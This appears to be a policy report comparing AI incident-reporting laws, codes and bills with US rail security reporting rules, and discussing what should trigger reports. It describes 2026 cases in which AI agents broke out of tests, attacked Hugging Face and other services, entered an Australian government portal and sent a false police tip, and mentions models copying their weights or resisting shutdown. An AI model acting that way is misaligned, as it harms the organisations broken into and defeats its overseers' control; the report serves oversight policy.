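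Two further documents interpret the duty, but neither has the force of law. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission intends to read the act, and a court could read it differently.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act, while the others have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. The code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for an initial report, which depend on the harm:

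- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model's copying of its own weights to the outside
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

Developers have more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, perhaps because the deadlines depend on how much others can still do. A disrupted power grid or a stolen model can keep causing damage while the authorities wait. With a death, someone has usually already told a doctor or the police, and the remaining question is whether the model was involved.

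All four deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. They apply even if the company has not proved that the model caused the harm, because the code also covers cases where it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of resolution. Of the laws and guidance covered here, the code comes closest to the staged reporting that Wei and Heim and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed.

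The EU rules also leave a gap before release, because the act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI described the model that entered the Australian Medicare portal as experimental, and a company could argue that Article 55 would not cover a similar model that entered a European ministry's website. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, since they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. California's law avoids the argument by covering a company as soon as it starts training a frontier model.

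The Hugging Face case is now testing the European rules. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, and that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They say it is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. If OpenAI argues that it did not, the investigation could settle whether a "serious incident" includes a break-in that injured nobody, which the Commission's guidelines cannot settle by themselves.

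### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), who published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe it as a departure from an approach to AI regulation that had been voluntary, at least in name.

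The statement lacks much of the detail a legal text needs. It doesn't define an incident, so "incidents involving their models" could cover anything from a break-in at a bank to a chatbot's rude answer. It doesn't set a number of hours for "immediately" or specify when that period begins. Anthropic had to be transparent with "the entities involved and the public", but the general demand doesn't name an office to receive other companies' reports. Curi and colleagues note that the statement left unclear how the government would enforce the demand and what the penalties would be.

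The statement also cites no statute. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier companies, apparently the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that President Trump and six companies signed in late September. MeriTalk describes the accord's safety principles as voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding". A voluntary agreement could at most commit the companies that signed it, but Curi and colleagues say the disclosure demand applies to all AI companies. A US president can order federal agencies to act, but normally needs authority from an act of Congress to impose duties on private companies.

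The White House's earlier executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also leaves this gap. Signed in June 2026, it gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days for work on the secure deployment of frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, the framework the order created for "covered frontier models" is voluntary.

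Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has offered existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as another basis for the demand. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he pointed to them in a television interview on 12 October, in which he said that developers must notify the government when problems arise. Elsewhere he spoke of working through the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* adds that legal experts doubt how well product-liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models, because legislators did not write them with such models in mind.

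Even if those laws fit perfectly, they would mostly serve other purposes. Product liability law determines who pays for harm, and anti-hacking law covers break-ins. Neither requires a developer to notify the government within a set time that its agent has left a test environment. A company that expects a lawsuit or an FTC inquiry may decide that early disclosure is safer, but the same threat can also encourage silence.

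Eight days after the statement, Jay Clayton, the task force's head, said mandatory rules were under consideration, so he seemed to accept that the duty did not yet exist. According to Stan, who cites Bloomberg, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules when it adopted its charter on 15 October.

The 9 October statement is best described as a political demand, but it may still influence companies. Frontier developers depend on the federal government for contracts and goodwill, and the officials making the demand include the chair of the FTC and a senior Pentagon official. A company that openly ignored it would be taking a considerable risk. But political pressure works best on incidents that officials already know about, and the statement gives a company's lawyers no standard for judging borderline cases.

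Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another of the task force's vice chairs, was assigned to turn the demand into a procedure. Stan reports that Michael will build a reporting system for AI companies that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) and other problems. The inclusion of jailbreaks suggests that the system will cover misuse by people as well as agents that exceed their instructions.

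The task force has 120 days to deliver recommendations. This period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if counted from the adoption of the charter, as Stan does.

### Voluntary federal practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published the ten voluntary practices on 16 October, a week after the statement. The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although the agencies suggest that companies deploying such agents may also use them.

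According to National Law Review's summary of the three practices on reporting, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, this would include JFrog and the four services whose accounts the agents had entered. The developer should also share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident at the affected organisations.

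Developers notify the government in two steps. They first meet any legal duties that apply, including cybersecurity reporting to CISA and to law enforcement. They then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. An ordinary cybersecurity report might record that someone used a stolen password but omit that the agent went looking for one because its test was too hard.

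This order makes legal sense, but the report most useful for understanding AI incidents comes second and is optional. The practices also give no deadline in hours for that report. They let each company choose its own incident criteria and severity scores, so two developers could both follow the guidance and still report different events.

National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Companies often come to feel obliged to follow American guidance in this way, though it takes years and usually a few court cases.

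On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed dates for some of the accord's commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. Those controls should help ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

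The milestones CNA lists don't include a duty to report incidents to anyone outside the company. They may still shorten the detection delay, which was the longer delay in the 2026 cases. An auditor who reviewed the logs monthly could have found the Philadelphia tip well before late September. But without a reporting duty, the auditor's finding might go no further than the company's board.

### Bills in Congress

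Several bills would create the federal reporting duty that the White House statement assumed. The most direct is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that developers would have to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. The requirement would cover dangerous capabilities and security breaches as well as safety incidents, so a worrying test result might count even if the model never left the laboratory.

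Under the bill, the department would decide which models to cover and would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts, so nobody can tell yet whether the bill would have required developers to report the breakouts of 2026. The department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports on to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs, who might not hear of an incident until nine days after its discovery.

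The FRONTIER Act is broader and has changed since its introduction on 23 July. The original bill would have required companies that train frontier models to report safety incidents, publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, and submit to review by independent organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. According to the office of its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, the bill would also have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with a single national regime.

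Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a large change from the summer. If one passed, a developer might have to report the same incident to the federal government and to several states on different deadlines.

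The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. These evaluators might learn of a breakout without waiting for a report, at least if it happened during a test they were watching. However, most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem.

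A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the secretary of defense to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Such a duty would apply only to the military's suppliers, but it might be easier to pass than a general one because companies that sell to the military already accept many conditions that Congress has not imposed on everyone else.

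None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The instruments compared

This comparison generously assumes that every 2026 case met every law's or code's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Its deadline to report would have been 22 July under California's proposed 48-hour rule, 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July under the EU code, 27 July under Moran's bill and 4 August under California's current law. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all of these deadlines.

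Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins seven days after it began to find them. That would have met the deadline in California's current law and just met the one in Moran's bill, but missed the others. The Australian notice went out about 26 days after discovery and would have missed all of them.

The two AI reporting laws now in force, California's and the EU's, don't require a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. That duty would have helped the victims of 2026 most. Services Australia might not have benefited even if OpenAI had complied with both laws, because the reports would have gone to Californian and EU authorities. The expectation that developers notify victims appears only in the White House statement, which has no clear legal force, and in the federal practices, which are voluntary.

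The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Standing | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Reporting clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law, in force | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; police or a public safety agency in urgent cases | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
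| New York, RAISE Act | Law, in effect from the beginning of 2027 | Essentially California's definition | State government (DIGIT monitors incidents) | 72 hours; descriptions of the starting moment differ |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, in effect from the beginning of 2027 | Essentially California's definition | State government | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law, in force | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
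| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | As under Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
| European Commission guidelines | Non-binding guidance | Cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents | As under Article 55 | None of their own |
| Super Intelligence Force statement, 9 October | Political demand | "Incidents involving their models" | Affected entities and the public, in Anthropic's case | "Immediately" |
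| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Affected parties, then government, then the public where required | No fixed number of hours |
| Accord milestones, 3 December | Voluntary commitments | No reporting duty among those announced | None | None |
| California panel's recommendations | Proposal | A wider range of safety incidents | Government agencies | 48 hours for critical safety incidents |
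| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, with thresholds still to be set | Commerce Department | 7 days from discovery |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill, since revised | Safety incidents | Federal government | No deadline reported |

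## How rail regulation combines fast reports with a coordinator on call

Since 2008, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has required American railways to report possible threats and to name a security coordinator it can reach at any hour. At the end of 2021, it added a similar pair of duties for cyberattacks. Accidents fall under separate rules with their own deadlines.

The accident rules have triggers that anyone can recognise, such as a death or an evacuation. Under the security rules, railway staff are supposed to report things that merely look suspicious, and auditors found that companies interpreted these rules very differently. An AI agent behaving oddly in a test is more like a suspicious package than a derailment, so the security rules are the closer but less encouraging guide for AI.

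### The coordinator, and why a switchboard was not enough

Under 49 CFR 1570.201, reproduced in FindLaw's *Security Coordinator*, each railway must appoint a primary coordinator and at least one alternate "at the corporate level" and ensure that TSA can reach at least one of them at all hours. The railway gives TSA their names, job titles, citizenship, telephone numbers and email addresses. They may have other jobs. They are TSA's main contacts for intelligence and security matters, and they also coordinate with the police and emergency services. Tourist and historic railways need a coordinator only if TSA warns them in writing of a threat.

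When TSA extended the rule to higher-risk bus companies in 2020, two commenters asked for a looser duty for railways. They suggested that a railway should only have to maintain a round-the-clock way for TSA to reach the coordinators. TSA refused, explaining in *Security Training for Surface Transportation Employees* (2020) that during a serious threat it may have to speak to a company repeatedly as the information changes, which works badly if someone new answers each time. The person who answers must also understand the security problem, be able to raise it with the company's leaders, and recognise when to call for an emergency response.

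The argument is sensible, but TSA supported it with "commonly accepted principles of emergency and security management" and didn't describe any incident in which a coordinator had changed the outcome. The rule also only partly provides the continuity TSA wants. Only one of the named people has to be accessible, so TSA might speak to the primary coordinator at noon and an alternate at midnight, though it would know in advance who both were.

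For some questions, TSA accepts an answer from whoever picks up the phone. The 2008 regulations, as they stood in TSA (2018), require railways carrying certain dangerous materials to tell the agency on request where a rail car is. The largest freight railways have five minutes to locate one car and 30 minutes for two or more. They must give TSA a telephone number that someone monitors at all times, and an answering machine or a pager doesn't count. It doesn't matter who looks up a car's location, but TSA wants someone with access to the company's leadership when the question is whether to stop the train.

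The coordinator's main job is to receive information. Congress required coordinators for higher-risk railways and bus companies in a 2007 law passed in response to the 9/11 Commission. In the passage on buses that TSA quotes, Congress wanted someone with authority to carry out the company's security plan and "to receive immediate communications from appropriate Federal officials". The government would learn of a plot and warn the railway, but with AI incidents the developer usually knows first and needs to tell the government.

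The regulation makes the company as a whole responsible for sending reports, not the coordinator, and does so in a separate section, 49 CFR 1570.203. A railway could therefore have an excellent coordinator and still leave its staff unsure who is supposed to call TSA.

### Why "immediately" became 24 hours

The 2008 rule required a railway to "immediately report" potential threats and significant security concerns by telephone. Companies must still report as soon as possible, but since 2020 they have had up to 24 hours from "initial discovery", according to the text in FindLaw's *Reporting significant security concerns*.

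TSA gave two reasons for the change. In an emergency, a railway should first call the people who can help, and TSA is not one of them. TSA had also learned from almost a decade of railway reports that companies send better reports when they have time to check that an event belongs on the list. It did not want to allow more than 24 hours, because after that the information might be too old to use.

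In October 2026, the White House demanded that AI companies "immediately disclose" incidents, though TSA had already dropped the word "immediately". TSA's first reason for dropping it applies well to an AI developer that is still trying to shut down a runaway agent. Its second reason is weaker in cases like the Australian one, where the developer had already spent weeks checking.

The 24 hours start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and an employee's awareness counts as the company's. If a track worker finds a cut lock on Monday morning, the clock starts then, even if the coordinator doesn't hear about it until Tuesday. What the local police know doesn't count, because they do not always tell the railway promptly about incidents on its property.

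This would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw early signals but leaders missed their significance. Under TSA's approach, the leaders' ignorance would not have delayed the reporting deadline if the staff on call had known of a reportable event. People could still have disputed whether the staff knew of an *incident* or only of some odd network traffic, because TSA's rule settles whose knowledge counts, but how much they need to know depends on the trigger.

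Several commenters objected that 24 hours was too short because some transit agencies might not know by then what the threat was. TSA kept the limit, and the contents of the report make that easier to defend. A railway gives the following details "as available and applicable":

- the name and contact details of the person reporting
- the train, vehicle or building affected, where it is, and the train or vehicle's route
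- a description of the threat or incident, including whom the company has notified and what it has done
- names or descriptions of people and vehicles thought to be involved
- the source of any information about a threat

The list does not require the railway to explain the cause or prove that anyone meant harm. An AI developer could supply equivalent information within a day of finding its agent in someone else's database, because it would know which model was involved, which system the agent had entered and whether the test was still running.

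A few commenters raised a different worry, liability. If a company reported a warning sign, nobody acted on it, and an attack followed, the report would show that the company had known.

### The thirteen categories

An appendix to the rule lists 13 kinds of reportable event, which fall into roughly three groups in the text that FindLaw reproduces:

- *Hostile or dishonest acts:* intrusion or interference, misrepresentation of identity, theft, sabotage or tampering, cyberattack, and spoken or written threats.
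- *Unusual interest in the railway:* questions about its operations or security, probing of its defences, photography, and surveillance.
- *Suspicious objects and behaviour:* stockpiling of worrying materials by an employee, weapons, and suspicious items or activity that disrupt operations.

No reporting category requires a death or an injury, and several cover things that usually turn out to be innocent, because the aim is to catch preparations for an attack. By contrast, most of the triggers in the AI reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois depend on death, injury or catastrophic risk.

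Broad triggers have drawbacks. Photography is reportable only if someone does it "in a manner that may pose a risk to transportation or national security", and a station employee has to tell such a person from a railway enthusiast. Attempted intrusions into computer systems are reportable however minor they are, and most large organisations face them constantly. The list of reportable events is also not exhaustive, so a company can't safely assume that an event is exempt because it fits no category.

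### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the first version of the rule was working. GAO's *Passenger Rail Security* (2012) covers reports and inspections from January 2011 to June 2012 and draws on interviews with 19 of the country's 50 busiest passenger rail systems. GAO chose the 19 deliberately and warns that they don't represent the whole industry.

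Among seven systems whose reports GAO analysed, the number of incidents reported per million riders varied more than 90-fold, from 0.25 to 23.15. The systems differ in size and local crime, but TSA's local inspectors had also given them contradictory instructions. Inspectors told one railway to report everyone struck by a train, because anybody on the tracks must have breached security. Inspectors elsewhere agreed with a railway that left out most such cases because they were usually suicides. Railways also treated guns differently. One reported every gun its police found, while another saw no need to tell TSA about a fare dodger carrying a gun.

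Railways predicted this before the rule took effect in 2008, telling TSA that the definition was too broad and would make serious threats hard to find among trivial reports. TSA declined to narrow the definition because it wanted as much data as possible for spotting patterns.

TSA then connected very few of the incident reports it received. In the month of data that GAO checked, 106 of 152 passenger rail incidents were labelled "Not Applicable" or "Other Rail Incidents", and at least 25 of those belonged in a more informative category. TSA couldn't say how many incidents it had received in total, or how many came from any particular railway. When Congress asked how often people broke into rail tunnels, the agency had to go back to the railways and their trade associations for the figures.

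The industry spotted most of the patterns that emerged. A freight railway group noticed that people were impersonating federal officials at several companies and warned its members. One passenger system identified five similar incidents involving suspicious items over 19 months and circulated a briefing, which reached TSA. Local inspectors responded by citing the railway for failing to report two of the five incidents, and the other three never entered TSA's database. Railway officials told GAO they generally found little value in reporting.

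Enforcement was also inconsistent. Seven of the 19 systems had at least 18 inspections during the period, and three had none. TSA cited one railway for not reporting a knife but allowed another to leave out similar cases. It cited a third over a suspicious item in a bus garage, which the rule did not cover at the time. Some inspectors hesitated to find fault because they feared that railways would withdraw from voluntary security programmes.

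One large city's rail system reported nothing for 18 months. Its officials said they had never clearly identified who was responsible for reporting. The local inspectors thought it highly unlikely that no incidents had occurred, but they had not inspected the system and said they lacked access to its police records. GAO found a local news report online about a suspicious item that delayed trains in 2011, an incident the railway should have reported.

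That case bears directly on both duties. By then, railways had been required to name a coordinator for more than two years, but the requirement had not ensured that anyone at this railway answered the phone.

TSA accepted GAO's recommendations. By August 2013 it was producing regular reports on trends, according to GAO's *Surface Transportation Security*, although GAO had not assessed how effective they were. TSA introduced the detailed list of 13 categories, revised partly in response to GAO, only in the 2020 rule. The audit therefore describes an older version of the system, and there is less evidence on whether the current one works better.

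### Cyberattacks: a second coordinator and a second report

TSA sets its cyber rules for rail in two parallel series of directives, 1580-21-01 for freight and 1582-21-01 for passenger railways and transit systems. Both require companies to name a cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate. According to PubKGroup's summary at the time, companies had to name them by 31 December 2021 and report cyber incidents to CISA within 24 hours.

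The cyber coordinator must meet stricter conditions than the ordinary security coordinator. The original passenger directive, TSA's *Security Directive 1582-21-01*, requires the coordinator to be a US citizen, eligible for a security clearance, and reachable by TSA and CISA at all hours. The clearance condition makes sense if officials may need to pass on secret intelligence, but it restricts whom a company can appoint. TSA has since relaxed the citizenship rule. From January 2026, a foreign coordinator can serve if they belong to a trusted-traveller scheme such as Global Entry or NEXUS, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Seeks Feedback on Bus and Train Cyber Security Reporting* (2026). AI developers recruit internationally and would probably need a similar exception.

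Under the 2021 directives, reportable incidents include unauthorised access to a computer system, malicious software, denial-of-service attacks, and anything else that disrupts or could disrupt operations. An event is reportable even while the company is still investigating whether it was malicious. If some of the facts are missing, the company sends an initial report on time and supplements it later. This is the part of the rail rules best suited to AI, because it requires companies to report what they know while they are still uncertain about the rest.

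It is unclear whether the limit is still 24 hours. PolicyRisk, summarising a TSA notice from April 2026, reports a limit of 72 hours after the company identifies an incident, along with a voluntary call to TSA within 12 hours of discovery. But the 72-hour figure is doubtful, because PolicyRisk cites 49 CFR 1570.203 for it and that regulation sets a limit of 24 hours.

### Five years of temporary rules

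TSA issued the cyber directives under an emergency power that lets it skip the usual public consultation. These directives lapse after 90 days unless a board of officials from several departments ratifies them, and they last at most a year even if ratified. TSA has therefore had to keep renewing them. It lists renewals in October 2022, 2023 and 2024, and a revision followed in January 2026.

In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent replacement, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, which would cover pipelines and railways and place a more limited reporting duty on bus companies. TSA (2024) describes the main element as a comprehensive cyber risk management programme for higher-risk operators. Consultation closed in February 2025, and later that year a federal appeals court noted that TSA had taken no further step towards a final rule. In September 2026 TSA was still seeking approval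 to collect information under the existing arrangements (*Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review*).

In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (FindLaw), the Canadian railway company CN challenged a related series of directives requiring railways to divide up their computer networks, monitor them continuously and install security updates. CN argued that an emergency is a definite, unforeseen event, like a fire or a flood, not a threat that has persisted for years. The judges found this intuitively appealing but rejected it because the statute lets TSA act whenever it determines that a directive must be issued immediately to protect transport security. They also noted that the United States has been in a declared state of emergency over Iran since 1979.

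CN also complained that TSA had not weighed costs against benefits. The court held that the statute requires TSA to do so for regulations but not for directives. TSA had estimated that the permanent programme would cost freight railways about $100 million a year, much of which they were already spending to comply with the directives.

Very little of that money would go on telephone reports. The estimate covers the whole programme, including the technical defences. PolicyRisk gives a paperwork burden of 210,684 hours a year across 846 respondents, or about 249 hours each, but this also includes security plans and annual assessments. The 2020 rule was expected to cost $52.3 million over ten years, including staff training. None of these figures isolates the cost of naming a coordinator and reporting incidents, so the $100 million does not support an argument that a reporting duty for AI would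 be expensive.

Railways also questioned whether the directives were necessary. Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads told Congress in 2021 that they would create "erroneous perceptions" that railways lacked effective security. The association said its members had been reporting significant cyber threats to the government since 2014, according to Duo's *TSA issues security rules for rail operators*. Companies also worried about how the government would handle their sensitive information, and a TSA official said this had influenced what the 2024 proposal would require them to submit (Livesay, 2024, *TSA official*).

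The legal history offers more lessons for AI than the cost does. TSA could impose a reporting duty within weeks because Congress had already given it that power. The Super Intelligence Force has not identified a comparable statute to support its demand. If Congress did create an emergency power for AI, TSA's experience suggests that the agency holding it might still be renewing its temporary rules five years later.

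### Accidents have clearer triggers

A railway rarely has to wonder whether a train has crashed. Under 49 CFR 840.3, it must telephone the National Response Center, a federal emergency hotline, so that the National Transportation Safety Board can decide whether to investigate. The call must come at the earliest practicable time, and no later than two hours after an accident that does any of the following:

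- kills a passenger or employee, or puts two or more passengers or crew in hospital with serious injuries
- forces the evacuation of a passenger train
- damages a tank car or container so that hazardous material escapes, or forces the public to evacuate
- kills someone at a level crossing

The railway has four hours to report an accident if the only consequence is property damage above $150,000, or above $25,000 when a passenger train is involved. It needs only a preliminary estimate of the damage.

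The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, has an overlapping rule in 49 CFR 225.9 that requires railways to call the same hotline "immediately". When the duty to report depends on a fact or an estimate that the railway doesn't yet have, a report counts as immediate if the railway makes it as soon as possible after it determined the fact or estimate, or reasonably could have, whichever comes first. The railway may take into account the safety of the people affected.

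Adding the railway rule's words "reasonably could have" would close a gap in any AI law that starts the reporting clock when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, as New York's does in Governor Hochul's description. A developer that could have read its logs on Tuesday would then get no extra time to report by waiting until Friday to read them.

Britain's Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005 use three schedules to sort, by urgency, the events that companies must report to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Companies must report events in the first schedule immediately, those in the second within days, and those in the third in a monthly return. An investigator may want to see a wrecked train before anyone moves it, so a phone call the next morning could be too late. Minor events are mainly useful in bulk, so a monthly list is enough.

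Rail's separate reporting schedules seem a better approach for AI than a single deadline for everything. A model copying its own weights to an outside server and a model submitting a junk web form could both be reportable, but the junk form need not be urgent. The difficulty is deciding which schedule applies before anyone understands the event, which is seldom a problem with a derailment.

### How far the comparison goes

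The small parts of the rail rules are the easiest to apply to AI developers. The reporting deadline runs from when an employee learns of the incident, the first report contains only the information available, and each side knows how to reach the other. TSA's *Regulatory requirements* directs companies to a single telephone number at its operations centre, which is staffed at all hours, and TSA tells coordinators directly when the reporting arrangements change. A similar exchange of contact details would have kept OpenAI's notice to Services Australia out of a general inbox.

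An AI rule should differ from the rail model in one respect, by stating who sends the report. The rail system that sent no reports for 18 months had not settled whose job it was. Making the coordinator responsible for outgoing reports as well as incoming calls would add almost no burden, although the coordinator would still depend on colleagues to pass on what they had seen.

Having a settled regulator helps rail, but less than it might seem. TSA had about 400 surface inspectors in 2012, and their local offices still disagreed about what the rule meant. One office cited Amtrak, the national passenger railway, for not reporting an incident that another office had told it to ignore. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* notes that three agencies within the Department of Homeland Security have overlapping cybersecurity jurisdiction over transport and critical infrastructure. Consistent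 regulation might even be easier for AI, because a single office could oversee the handful of frontier developers and give them all the same answers.

A larger difference is that outsiders can see a railway. Passengers, police officers and reporters notice when a station closes, so GAO could find an unreported incident with an internet search. The public cannot see into an AI developer's test environment, and in 2026 even some of the organisations that the agents broke into did not notice.

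Railways and AI developers also have different incentives to report. When a railway reports a trespasser or a bomb threat, it is usually the victim and loses little but time by reporting. After a crash, the railway may well be to blame, but it can't hide the crash. A developer reporting a control incident is reporting a failure of its own product that nobody else may ever discover. Neither set of rail rules was designed for a company in that position, so evidence that railways comply would be a weak basis for predicting whether AI developers would.

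Amtrak's response to its own confusion suggests a partial remedy. In 2010 it agreed with TSA to send all its reports through one national communications centre in Philadelphia. One to three times a month, a TSA official there picks incidents at random from Amtrak's internal records and checks whether the company reported them. According to GAO, Amtrak and TSA officials thought this worked well, although other TSA offices still carried out 116 of the 145 inspections of Amtrak over 19 months.

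An inspector could do the same with the alerts from a developer's monitoring tools, choosing a few each month and asking what happened to them. If the inspector had happened to choose the OpenAI alert of 27 June 2026, this check might have found it before the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. It would not have found the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because nobody had flagged it, even though it was in Anthropic's records.

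## Which AI incidents should trigger an immediate report

An AI incident warrants an immediate report if people outside the company could still act on the news, for example by shutting out an intruder or warning others who are exposed. The trigger also has to depend on facts the developer's staff can see when they discover the incident. California's law and the EU's AI Act mostly base reporting on how much harm an incident did, which staff often can't know for weeks. A short list of events would be a better trigger for the first notice, starting with an AI agent entering someone else's system without permission.

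### Harm, events and capabilities

Triggers based on harm are popular with legislators because they produce few reports, and hardly anyone disputes that a death is serious. They suit industries in which harm is quick and visible. But when an AI agent breaks into a database, the harm may appear months later or never, and the developer cannot easily measure it because only the database's owner knows what the records were worth. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also notes that many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised them for it. For example, it is unclear whether copying a few hundred rows of data does "serious harm to property".

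By the time harm is certain, it may be too late to limit it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* makes this point about incidents that cross borders, which governments must learn of early enough to contain the damage together.

An event trigger instead names specific events that must be reported, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's attempt to switch off its monitoring. Representative Moran's bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, partly takes this approach. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to weights and any model that tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Australia may also adopt event triggers. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review that followed the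 Medicare breach, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. One is to consider mandatory reporting, which could cover improper model behaviour and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents.

If a law lists the events that must be reported, staff can usually check the logs for them without estimating their consequences. But someone has to think of those events in advance, and probably no one drafting a law in 2025 would have thought of a false tip about a murder. Broad wording such as "improper model behaviour" avoids that problem but leads to the same confusion that auditors found on the railways, where each company decided for itself what looked suspicious.

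Capability triggers concern what a model could do, even if nothing has gone wrong. Moran's bill would cover capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and evidence that a model can, by itself, speed up the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would give outside evaluators a similar duty. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that registered evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models, and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department of any "imminent enumerated risk".

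Governments have good reason to want warnings about dangerous capabilities, because defending a power grid against a new kind of attack takes far longer than a few days. For the same reason, a delay of a few hours in reporting seldom matters. The capability will still exist next week, and a rushed measurement may be wrong. The exception is a model that customers already use or will soon receive, because the developer may have only days to restrict it.

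### Ortega's alternative: a weakened safety argument

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, proposes basing the trigger on a "national security case" rather than a fixed list. The developer would write this case before releasing a frontier model, as a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that the model does not pose a serious cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, such as that the model can't help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws. Test results support the narrower claims. For example, the developer could have novices try the task with and without the model to check whether it makes them any better at it.

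An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. In Ortega's worked example, a company has claimed that its safeguards reliably stop people from using its model for cyberattacks, then finds that someone has used it to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The event is reportable because the emails show that the safeguards failed. A trigger based on harm would not apply, since nobody has clicked on a link yet. The company telephones the government six hours after the discovery, and officials warn the grid before the attack succeeds.

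Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead" to harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. He imagines a response team that learns its model will be used to strengthen an attack that overwhelms a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If nobody on the team knows about water systems, they may be unable to say what could plausibly follow. Comparing the event with a written claim is easier because the company has already done much of the thinking.

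The proposal has several gaps, most of which Ortega acknowledges. A company could reduce its reporting duties by claiming as little as possible, so he suggests that the government review each case and insist on certain high-level claims. He also leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, which is a large omission because almost any surprising result weakens a claim slightly. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) describes an incident as something that *invalidates* the safety case by weakening a claim. A company that reported only invalidated safety cases would send far fewer reports than one that reported every weakened claim.

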